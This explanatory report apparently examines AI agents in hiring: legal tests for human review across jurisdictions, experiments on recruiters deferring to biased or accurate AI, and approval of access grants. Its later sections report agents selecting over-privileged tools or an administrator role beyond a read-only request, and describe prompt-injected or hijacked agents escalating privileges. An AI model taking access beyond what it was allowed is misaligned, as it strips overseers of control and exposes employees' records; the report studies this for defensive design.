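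Careful review therefore has different legal effects under the two laws. If a manager genuinely considers all 400 applications, the decisions fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The agent is still high-risk under the AI Act, and her review fulfils only one of the employer's duties. According to National Law Review, the duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027. Until then, EU applicants must rely mainly on the GDPR and national employment and discrimination law.

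### California, New York City and Colorado

California's privacy rules come closest to the UK test. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and "substantially replaces" means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The recruiter had the authority and may well understand the scores, but she did not analyse anything else about the 380 applicants, so California would probably treat their rejections as automated. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

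New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules limit this phrase to cases where the employer relies solely on a score or similar output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment. The recruiter relied solely on the score for the 380, so the law covers the tool. The employer must therefore have had an independent bias audit within the past year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

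New York's Local Law 144 is a poor guide to whether a person made the decision. An employer could avoid the law by making the score one of three equally weighted criteria, even if its recruiters were careless about all three, yet the law still applies when recruiters study every file if the score counts for more than any other criterion. The weights are, however, easier for an outsider to check than the quality of a recruiter's attention.

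Colorado's new AI law can apply to an employer even when a person makes the decision. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated decision-making technology that an employer uses "to materially influence a consequential decision", and it expressly protects job applicants who live in the state. The technology includes rankings and scores that "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual, according to the law firm Proskauer. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review. It replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect.

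Colorado's law does not cover tools that an employer uses solely to summarise, organise or route information for human review, or for a few similar tasks. This could lead to arguments about what counts as organising. An agent that sorted the 400 applications by date would be organising them, but one that sorted them by predicted suitability would be producing a ranking. The employer would struggle to argue that the ranking did not influence which 20 files the recruiter opened.

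According to the law firm Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*, covered employers must give notice before using the technology, offer rejected applicants a chance to correct their data and obtain meaningful human review, and keep records for three years. Epstein Becker Green's *Inside Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189* adds that applicants can request the review only "when reasonable", and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Human involvement in Colorado is thus mainly a remedy for the applicant, whereas in California it can mean the rules don't apply to the employer.

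A separate California law from September 2026 deals with firing decisions, so it matters for the company's existing staff but is of little use to people the company never hired.

### The vendor's share in *Mobley v. Workday*

Discrimination law raises the question of whether a software vendor, as well as the employer, made the decision. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which sells HR systems, and employers rejected him every time. He claims the software discriminates by age, race and disability. Workday argued that the relevant laws did not cover it because it supplies tools and employers do the hiring.

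In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that it carried out a task on their behalf. She relied on Mobley's allegation that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and so took part in the decision instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria. She saw no reason to distinguish between delegating rejections to software and delegating them to people. In May 2025, she let the age claims go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide.

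Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. In May 2026, Tech Times still described the case as a live threat and reported that more than 10,000 companies used Workday's AI platform. If the claim succeeds, a recruiter's click would not protect the vendor, just as the bank's signature did not protect SCHUFA. It wouldn't protect the employer either, because US employers can be liable for discriminatory rejections whether a manager or a machine chose whom to reject. Employers therefore gain much less under these laws from proving that a person decided.

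### The same workflow under seven rules

Suppose the company tries to fix its process by having the recruiter read all 400 applications. She still sees the agent's scores, but she looks at the evidence, can overrule the ranking and sometimes does. This changes the legal position under some of the rules but not others.

| Rule | She opens 20 files | She reads all 400, with the scores |
|---|---|---|
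| UK data protection law | 380 automated rejections | A person decided |
| US principal-basis test | High-impact | Not high-impact, if the record shows her own reasons |
| GDPR Article 22 | 380 automated rejections, unlawful without an exception | A person decided, unless she still draws strongly on the scores |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |
| California privacy rules | Probably covered | Not covered, if she understands the scores |
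| New York City Local Law 144 | Covered | Not covered, unless the score outweighs each other criterion or overrules her |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Covered | Covered, if the scores still materially influence her |

Having someone click a button isn't enough to satisfy any of the seven. The UK test, California's rules and the AI Act's oversight duties also call for a person who understands the output and has the authority to reject it. Kupor's test focuses more on the reasons in the file than on the person. A recruiter who has every qualification on the UK list could still fail it if she copies the agent's reasoning into her notes.

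The rules differ most when the recruiter is conscientious but influenced. She may read an application more sceptically because she has already seen a score of 41 beside the name. Colorado's wording can cover this influence even if she gives full reasons of her own, and *SCHUFA* might if the influence is strong enough. The UK guidance warns against giving the tool's recommendation disproportionate weight, but she and her employer may both be unable to tell how much weight she gave it. Hiding the scores until she has recorded a view would help under all of these tests, but it would also remove much of the time saving the company bought the agent for.

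The company could instead drop the scores and have the agent extract only qualifications and dates. It would then have a good claim to Colorado's exclusion for tools that organise information, and perhaps to the AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks. The recruiter would still have to read the files, because someone who rejected 380 people based on one-line summaries might never learn about the field hospital.

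If the company keeps its original process, the options for the applicant at number 210 depend on where she applied. In London, she can ask for an explanation and a human review. In Berlin, she can argue that the company had no right to let a system reject her. In Denver, from January 2027, she can correct her data and ask for a review when that is reasonable. In New York City, she should have received advance notice and can read a summary of the bias audit, but Local Law 144 does not entitle her to have a person review her application.

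## Does human review improve the choice of candidates?

A recruiter who reads all 400 applications and records her own reasons would satisfy most of these rules, but she could still pick a worse candidate than the agent would have, or be less fair to some groups of applicants. Seeing the agent's scores could also improve or worsen her judgment. Researchers have usually studied these possibilities separately. For example, an experiment showing that people copy a biased tool doesn't establish whether they would choose better workers without it.

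### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Some of the best evidence against relying on managers' judgment predates today's language models. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) covers 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online questionnaire about applicants' technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red score. Managers saw the score but could hire whomever they preferred.

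Workers hired with the test stayed substantially longer than similar workers hired without it, by about 15% according to an earlier draft of *Discretion in Hiring*. Hoffman and colleagues could make this comparison because the firms introduced the test at different locations at different times. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. These differences matter to employers in this sector, where the typical worker who left had lasted only 99 days and had spent several weeks of that in paid training.

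The researchers then looked at 445 managers who had made 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants. They counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired someone over an unhired applicant with a higher score. The managers who made the most exceptions ended up with hires who left sooner, even when the managers had similar applicants to choose from. If they had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, their hires should have been better. The managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work, since the researchers found no sign that exceptions raised hourly output among the quarter or so of hires for whom they could see it.

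This complicates the case for letting a manager choose the field-hospital applicant at number 210, because hiring her would be an exception too. Some exceptions may well have been good, but managers who made many of them did worse on average, so a company cannot assume that an override reflects better information.

The study was not an experiment, however, and the researchers could not see job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data would show an exception the manager never chose. Workers may also quickly leave an office that applicants avoid, which would make exceptions look harmful even if the manager's judgment was sound. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit this problem with further analyses but could not remove it. The jobs studied were also simple and done individually. A manager's judgment may help more when a company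 hires someone to lead a team, where a questionnaire is probably less predictive.

### An AI interviewer and a human decider

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a different division of work in a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and the researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants also took a test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

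| Share of all applicants in the group who | Human interviewer (13,557 applicants) | AI interviewer (40,103 applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

PSG's recruiters had not expected this. In a survey, 61% predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, and 48% predicted that fewer of the resulting hires would stay.

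The AI interviewer probably helped by being thorough. Both kinds of interviewer worked from the same guide of up to 14 topics, but the AI covered at least ten of them in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter of the human ones. But about 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical failures affected another 7%.

Recruiters made more offers after AI interviews, and more of the people who accepted turned up to start. Among those who started, about 82% in both groups were still employed a month later, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to weaker candidates. A month is a short time, but in the abstract of the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

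This is good evidence that a company can automate job interviews and hand the hiring choice back to a recruiter without getting worse results. When an AI had conducted the interview, recruiters in this experiment put more weight on the language test and less on the interview.

But the experiment cannot show that the recruiters' decisions added anything, because it had no group in which the AI decided. An agent applying a fixed rule to the same transcripts and test scores might have chosen equally well or better. The results are therefore as consistent with giving hiring choices to an AI as with leaving them to people.

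The comparison also changed whether recruiters judged their own interviews. They did in the human group, but in the AI group they judged interviews the AI had conducted. Some of the improvement might come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a company could do without AI by having one recruiter interview and another decide. Recruiters also knew which applicants the AI had interviewed. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, they took about twice as long to review those interviews, so the company saved less of their time than it might seem.

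Jabarian says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI is best suited to high-volume, structured roles. PSG's recruiters decided whether each applicant was good enough, and could hire everyone who was. A company choosing one person from 400 has to compare good candidates with each other, which is harder. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the study ended. That calls for some caution, but PSG had no role in the analysis and the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

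*Better Together* (2025) describes two experiments in which recruiters saw an AI's report on an interview alongside the résumé. The report led them to choose candidates whose résumés were weaker but whose skills the AI had rated higher. These choices were better only if the AI's assessments predict job performance more accurately than résumés do. Only about a quarter of invited applicants completed the 30-to-40-minute interview, so an employer that required it could lose many good candidates before anyone had judged them.

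### Whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation

Many people support human review because they expect it to catch discrimination. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so anyone who picked that candidate had probably not been paying attention.

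Participants first chose candidates without AI recommendations and then with simulated ones. Some simulated systems were neutral, some moderately favoured one racial group at rates the researchers had measured in real models, and some recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other.

Without AI, participants showed no significant preference between White and non-White candidates. When a moderately biased system favoured White candidates for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time. When the system recommended only White candidates for those jobs, participants favoured them 90% of the time. When it recommended only non-White candidates, participants favoured those candidates at about the same rate. Participants were evidently following the recommendations rather than using them to justify an existing prejudice.

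In the 90% figure, "favouring" a group means giving it two of the three places, because any participant who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. If 90% of decisions favour White candidates in this way, each White candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others has a 55% chance. That is a serious disparity, but the disadvantaged group still gets more than a third of the places. With only one place to fill, the same deference could exclude that group almost completely.

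Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor shifted towards the candidates it favoured when it was severely biased. Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they chose. This seemed to make them about 13% more likely to pick candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The University of Washington (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in training, but none of the direct comparisons behind the 13% figure was statistically significant, so the figure is a weak reason to buy a training programme.

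The experiment probably overstates how often careful recruiters would defer to the AI. Participants received the same pay whatever they chose, and because the four candidates were equally good, following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. They might have resisted a recommendation of someone plainly worse, such as the unsuitable candidate. But reviewers are least likely to notice discrimination in close decisions, because each choice looks defensible by itself.

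In a study by the European Commission's research centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do as many sums as they could in five minutes and play a game that measured how much money they would repay. In summer 2023, the researchers asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals to choose between pairs of these people. The professionals' pay depended partly on how well someone they had chosen performed.

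Some of the professionals chose alone. Others had advice from either a "generic" system, which took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, or a "fair" system, which ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent the generic one from causing discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. Before choosing, 60% of the professionals had said they preferred German applicants, and professionals from each country generally preferred their own nationals. A reviewer can therefore fail to correct a system's bias and can also reintroduce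 a bias that the developers removed.

The advice had less influence than in the American experiment. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed it in 55% of cases. If one applicant in each pair was clearly recommended, choosing at random would have matched the advice half the time. The applicants in this experiment differed visibly in education, income and interview score, so the professionals had other grounds for choosing between them. Wilson and colleagues had deliberately removed such differences.

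In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Their pay may also have influenced them. The generic hiring model predicted performance with 91% accuracy and the fair one with 85%, so participants who wanted to earn more had a reason to accept the generic model's discriminatory advice. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

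Neither experiment shows that removing the person would be fairer, which depends on how biased the agent is compared with the people it replaces. In the Philippine experiment, 3.3% of surveyed applicants reported gender discrimination after an AI interview, compared with 6% after a human one. Few applicants answered the survey, and people made the hiring decisions in both groups, but the difference suggests that recruiters can also be biased.

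### How biased the models are

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports a simulation in which some screening models discriminated significantly by gender and race, especially against Black men. According to *BiasLab* (2026), the models in that research favoured names associated with White people in 85% of cases and never favoured names associated with Black men over those associated with White men. These models convert a résumé and a job description into numbers and measure how similar they are, so an agent that reads and discusses applications might behave differently.

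The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025) reports on a comparison of freely available language models, in which the callback rate for women ranged from 1.4% with Mistral's Ministral to 87.3% with Google's Gemma. Most of the models also recommended equally qualified women for lower-paid jobs. An employer could therefore replace a bias against women with a bias against men just by changing models, and a recruiter reading the shortlist might not notice either bias.

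*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* examines models that choose between two CVs, whose choice can depend on a CV's position as well as the applicant's gender. The agent can detect the effect of position without a person reading the CVs. It can compare each pair in both orders and hand the pair to a manager if its answer changes.

Models may also prefer applications that a model has written. If so, applicants who paid for the right software would have an advantage over those who wrote their own. *BiasLab* measured a related but different preference, whether models favour the use of AI in hiring. It found that they uniformly do, and advises organisations not to rely on a model's own opinion when deciding whether to adopt AI for recruitment. An employer worried about AI-written applications could test for the first preference by having a model rewrite some applications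 without changing any facts and comparing the scores.

Most of these measurements come from older models, and results differ too much between models to assume that newer ones are fair. A good test should also show whether the model responds to qualifications, because a model that scored every applicant at random would show no racial bias. The audit *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026) covers both. Its 210 résumés add or remove particular qualifications for 14 job descriptions, and it separately tests whether indirect clues about an applicant's background change the model's decision. A company could run a similar audit before its agent reads any real applications, and would probably find more than a recruiter reviewing one application at a time.

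### When a better system makes the reviewer careless

Even an accurate agent and a skilled recruiter can work poorly together. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and judge each applicant's mathematical ability, with help from AI systems of different quality. Collins (2024) explains in *Human-AI collaboration* that the data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew each applicant's actual ability.

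Recruiters with the better AI made worse judgments than those with the weaker one. According to Big Think, they spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice, while recruiters with the weaker AI stayed alert and learned when to disagree with it. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that the more often the AI is right, the less a recruiter gains by checking it, so she makes less effort. If the loss from her reduced effort outweighs the gain from the better AI, their combined results get worse.

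Judging someone's maths ability from a résumé is an unusual task, and recruiters might try harder if they had to work with the people they chose. Comparing a better AI with a weaker one also doesn't test whether the recruiter improves on the AI working alone, which is what an employer most needs to know.

Human review improves the choice of candidates if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Suppose an agent gets 800 of 1,000 decisions right. A recruiter who corrects half of the 200 mistakes and wrongly overturns 4% of the correct decisions fixes 100 and spoils 32, leaving 868 correct. If the company switches to an agent that gets 950 right and her rates stay the same, she fixes 25 mistakes and spoils 38 correct decisions. That leaves 937 correct, fewer than the agent would have got right alone.

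More generally, if a is the share of decisions the agent gets right, q the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that she overturns, review improves accuracy only when

(1 − a) × q > a × f

With the better agent, even a free review would be worthwhile only if the recruiter overturned fewer than about 2.6% of the agent's correct decisions. If she approved everything without looking, the number of correct decisions would go back up to 950, but the company would be paying for a review that did nothing.

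Reviewers are more likely to pass this test when they have something definite to check. A recruiter can compare the expiry date in the agent's summary with the date on a nurse's licence, and she will rarely change a date that was right. Her doubts about whether someone will fit in are much less reliable. But factual checks have limits too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes experiments by Takano (2026) on claims in résumés that the evidence did not support. Human checkpoints and instructions to the model reduced different kinds of unsupported claims, so a company would do well to use both, though neither removed every subtle error.

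The same review covers two studies by Zhou and colleagues (2026), in which applicants reacted better to an organisation if a human manager reviewed an AI's decision to reject them. A company could reasonably value these reactions even if the manager rarely changed the result. But it should not present them as evidence that the decisions were more accurate, because applicants cannot see how good the review was.

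### Agents that hired their own staff

At least one company has let an AI agent choose employees. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave in real situations, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna received $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. In a post quoted by Blooloop, Andon Labs wrote that Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed people by phone and "in the end made a hiring decision".

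Felix Johnson, one of the people the AI agent hired, found the job on Indeed and was wary at first because of AI scams there. "I mean, an AI hired me," he told NBC News, and said he was impressed, a little jarred and very surprised. Andon Labs is the legal employer of the shop's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay. Another Andon Labs agent recruited a barista for a café in much the same way, from the advertisement to the offer, according to Fortune (2026).

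Andon Labs let Luna choose whom to employ, but Moneywise reports that the company's staff still approve significant purchases. Most people who reserve hiring for humans would want the reverse.

People also took part when Luna first dismissed an employee. For months, Luna had given the employee warnings and arranged extra training without taking any contractual action. It recommended dismissal only after someone reminded it of its own rules, and Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

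These cases show that an agent can carry out the whole hiring process, but they are too few to show whether it chooses well. Nobody had a human manager choose from the same applicants. Most of the details also come from Andon Labs, which benefits from the publicity. If Petersson is right, Luna was more patient than a typical manager, but perhaps only because it failed to apply its own rules.

### The applicants nobody hires

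A company never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so it cannot easily judge whether a manager was right to overrule the agent. The performance of the person she hired isn't enough to tell, because the agent's choice might have done even better than a good hire or worse than a bad one.

A useful score can also look useless when a company examines only the people it hired. If managers hire low-scoring applicants only when they have outstanding references, those few may perform as well as the high scorers. The company might then conclude that the score predicts nothing, even though most of the low scorers it rejected would have struggled. Hoffman and colleagues raise this possibility about their own data. If managers hired reds and yellows only when they saw hidden strengths, the test would separate good from bad applicants even better than the 12-day and 18-day differences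 suggest.

An agent that learns from the company's records has the same gap. If past managers always rejected people with career breaks, the records contain no examples of such people doing well, so the agent cannot discover that the managers were wrong.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing an outcome they know for everyone. Gaudeul and colleagues had all the applicants do sums before anyone chose between them, and Dell'Acqua used existing maths scores. Wilson and colleagues made the main candidates equally qualified, so qualifications could not explain any consistent preference for one group. These designs give clear answers, but doing sums for five minutes is very different from doing a job for a year.

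Jabarian and Henkel assigned applicants to groups at random and measured real employment, so they could fairly compare how many lasting hires came from each group. They could not tell how many of the rejected applicants would have made good employees. An interviewer could therefore help a company find more good workers while wrongly turning away hundreds of others.

### A trial that would settle the question

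A better trial would reverse Jabarian and Henkel's design by giving every applicant the same interview and varying who makes the decision. An employer would randomly divide applicants into three groups. The agent would decide alone for the first group, recruiters would decide without seeing the agent's scores for the second, and recruiters would see the scores before deciding for the third. Each group would fill the same number of posts, so that no method could look better just by hiring fewer people.

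Comparing the first two groups would show whether the agent or the recruiters chose better. The third group would show whether the two together did better than either alone. Jabarian and Henkel mention a study by Cowgill (2020) in which letting an algorithm override people's hiring decisions affected both offer acceptance and worker productivity, but that study predates current agents.

The employer would also have to hire a small random sample of the applicants each group rejected. This is the expensive part, but without it nobody could estimate how many good people each method turned away. Supervisors would rate each hire's work for a year without knowing who had chosen that person or whether the person came from the rejected sample. To measure fairness, the researchers could add pairs of fictitious applications that differed only in a name or a career break, and compare how often each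 version reached the interview stage.

Such a trial would be large but feasible. Detecting a rise from 55% to 60% in the share of hires who succeed would take about 1,500 hires in each group by the usual statistical standards. Jabarian and Henkel matched 4,160 applications to employment records from three months of recruiting, so a firm of PSG's size could make enough hires in about four months. The trial should probably run longer, because recruiters may check the agent much less carefully in the twentieth week than in the first. The country and the AI developer would also have to allow an agent to reject applicants on its own.

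The results would apply mainly to jobs like those PSG fills. A call centre can risk hiring some applicants at random because many of its workers leave within months anyway. No company would choose a head of department that way, and few appoint enough of them to compare the results, so it will probably remain unknown whether human review improves the choice of candidates for senior posts.

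## Why new access grants go to a person

Once the company has hired someone, it has to decide what she can open, read and change on its computers. Each permission matters because it changes what can happen later, even though it doesn't decide anyone's career and granting it has no immediate visible effect. How much harm it causes depends on what the employee, someone who steals her password or an agent working under her account later does with it.

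This also makes mistakes hard to notice. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* points out that people quickly detect a mechanism that wrongly refuses access, but in normal use may not notice one that wrongly allows it. A clerk who can't open the payroll records will complain within the hour, but one who was mistakenly given permission to edit them has no reason to mention it. An administrator or agent that learns from complaints will therefore learn to grant too much access.

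Some permissions let the holder get other permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether someone called O'Hara could in any way get access to a file. Answering that requires checking whether he has access now, whether he could change the list of people who do, and whether he could change who controls that list. Anyone who approves an administrator role therefore has to consider everything the holder could use it to access.

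### Least privilege and separation of duties

Under the principle of least privilege, every user and program should work with what Saltzer and Schroeder call "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, since fewer people and programs could have misused a given permission. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which STIG Viewer's *Least Privilege* reproduces, extends the principle to "processes acting on behalf of users", so the principle covers the agent's own account as well as the new employee's.

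Separation of duties divides a risky task so that nobody can misuse the system alone. NIST's glossary entry *SoD* gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a related principle, which banks apply to safe-deposit boxes by requiring two keys. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. OWASP's *Separation of duties* also calls for a separate party to monitor the action.

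An access request needs a second party to approve it, even when the requester is honest. Someone who misunderstands what her job requires will make the same mistake when she approves her own request. She knows what the access will do for her, but may not think about the colleagues whose records it exposes. An agent has the same problem, because refusing the request would hinder its task. If a forged email persuades the agent to request an administrator account, it will probably persuade the agent to approve the request too.

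Some commercial systems already enforce this separation. Oracle's *Advanced Access Requests Can't Be Approved by the Requester* describes a rule that stops users from approving requests they submit, even on someone else's behalf and even if they can approve other people's requests. A recruiting agent that requests a payroll account for someone else would be in that position. Microsoft also stops approvers from approving their own requests to activate a role, and it bars service principals, the identities that software runs under, from approving any.

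A person should approve new access grants, even though separation of duties alone would allow a second agent to do it. Two agents may both believe the same forged email, but a payroll manager can phone the new employee's supervisor to check. The manager can also be held accountable if the grant goes wrong.

### One request for payroll access

Suppose the new employee will spend her first three months checking warehouse workers' overtime against their pay. She needs to read the warehouse payroll records, so the agent tries to give her a "payroll reader" role. The system returns an error because nobody has set up her department code yet. The agent then finds that a "payroll administrator" role would also let her open the records by Monday, but with that role she could change salaries and bank details and give other people access.

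A model that followed OpenAI's Model Spec would treat those extra powers as a side effect to control, but many agents apparently don't. In tests across eight domains, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents commonly chose a tool with more privileges than the task needed, and did so more often after a tool temporarily failed. General safety training did not reliably prevent this, and prompt instructions were of limited help after failures. Additional training aimed at the problem worked much better.

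Labels showing how much power each tool has can also help. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that they reduced premature use of powerful tools in every model where it was common enough to measure, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. Combining the labels with an instruction to follow least privilege worked better still. A company could label its payroll roles in the same way, but the results may not carry over exactly because these agents were choosing tools, not roles for another person.

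The case where Claude chose a full administrator role when asked for read-only billing access is closer to the payroll request. Anthropic published it as one of three successes for its automatic check, so we can't tell from it how often the check misses such mistakes. The role was also easy to compare with the request, which specified both "read-only" and "billing". If the manager in the payroll example had asked only for the new employee to be "set up for payroll", the administrator role might have looked like a reasonable interpretation.

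### What the approver must see

The payroll manager can judge the agent's request only if it contains enough detail.

| The approver must see | In the payroll request | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking, and for whom | The recruiting agent, on the HR manager's instructions, for the new employee | Nobody with authority may have wanted the grant |
| For what task | Checking warehouse overtime against pay | The approver can't tell whether the employee needs access |
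| Which exact role | Payroll reader, warehouse records only | "Payroll access" could mean the administrator role |
| Until when | The end of her third month | The access may outlast the task |
| What else the role permits | Exporting the records to a spreadsheet | The approver considers only the intended use |
| How to revoke it | Remove the role and end any open sessions | Nobody knows how to act quickly if something goes wrong |

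The fifth row is the easiest to leave out, because the requester doesn't need to mention powers that the task doesn't use. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, which lists access-control changes among the common uses of human approval, recommends showing people exactly what an action will do, including all its arguments. That would reveal the role's name, but the payroll manager may not know everything the role allows, so the request should also list the role's permissions.

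AWS also recommends, in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, data sources and the potential consequences. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automatic check in case they are persuasive, and they could persuade a person too. It would be safer to take the list of permissions directly from the payroll system and show it before the agent's explanation. The manager would then see "can change bank details" before reading why the administrator role is convenient.

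### Revoking access does not undo its use

Suppose the manager approves the administrator role on Monday and the company notices the mistake on Thursday. Removing the employee's name from the access list stops her future attempts to use the records, as Saltzer and Schroeder explain, but it doesn't undo what happened in the previous three days. If she exported everyone's salaries, she still has the file. If someone stole her password and changed a colleague's bank details, that colleague's wages could go to the wrong account on Friday. If the thief also created a second administrator account, it would still work after the company closed the first.

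The company can correct the bank details if it knows about the change and close the second account if it finds it, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a salary. Even those two fixes depend on a record that an administrator could not alter. Under NIST's controls, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, the people who administer access should therefore not also administer audits.

Revocation can also take effect late, because a program may store the result of an earlier permission check and not check again. This is why the sixth row of the table includes ending open sessions. An expiry date limits the problem but does not remove it, since copying a payroll file takes seconds.

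### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) gives joint advice on these risks from cyber agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies recommend preventing agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. They also want system designers or operators to decide when an action needs approval, a decision "not delegated to the agentic AI system". An agent that could classify its own request as low-risk would in effect be approving it.

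The agencies' examples of actions that need a checkpoint include system resets and deleting critical records, but not access grants. Elsewhere, though, they advise developers to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They suggest approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a person as well when the stakes are high.

One of their scenarios shows why a company should also limit what the agent itself can do. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. A recruiting agent that could open administrator accounts would be just as useful to an attacker.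 The company could instead let the agent request accounts and have a separate system create them only after approval.

The agencies recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, rather than having a person approve every one. But they also say that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which, taken literally, would probably rule out letting an agent handle payroll access. Their job is to prevent breaches, and a company that has to get 50 new employees working on Monday might reasonably give more weight to avoiding delay. The agencies present scenarios, not measurements of how well human approval works.

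### Standing approvals

AWS's baseline is more permissive. Agents can carry out read-only operations alone, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and higher-risk operations need stricter approval, perhaps from several people or through a separate channel. The payroll request would need at least one reviewer, because giving an employee read access changes who can see the records. Someone handling the request could mistake it for a read-only operation.

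Like the Five Eyes agencies, AWS advises against letting the agent decide which tier applies. It recommends that fixed rules make that decision, because hostile text could cause a language model to mark a dangerous request as low-risk.

AWS also allows a reviewer to approve a pattern of operations once, so that matching requests go through without another approval. It calls these approvals "persistent trust grants" and warns that the reviewer then exercises judgment when making the grant rather than at each request. For example, the payroll manager might let the agent assign the warehouse reader role to new overtime analysts for three months at a time. If she instead let it "assign payroll roles", it could hand out the administrator role without asking her. AWS says nobody should issue such unlimited approvals, and that narrower ones should be auditable and revocable.

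People do issue standing approvals. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A standing approval is an access grant to the agent, so the payroll manager should want to know its exact scope and expiry date, as she would for an employee's access.

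### The case for automating routine grants

A company that hires 300 people a year and gives each of them eight standard permissions handles 2,400 requests a year. A hurried administrator could easily pick the wrong role from a menu or copy the permissions of whoever had the job before. Software could instead apply the same check to every request, comparing it with a written policy, such as "overtime analysts may read warehouse payroll records for three months", and granting only exact matches.

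The expected-loss rule supports granting requests that match the policy without asking an administrator. Suppose one matching request in a thousand is wrong, a mistake costs $5,000, and the company can recover half of that. An administrator who catches 80% of mistakes would prevent $2 of expected loss per request, while each careful review would cost $15. These figures are invented, but the error rate could be several times higher and the company would still save money by not asking.

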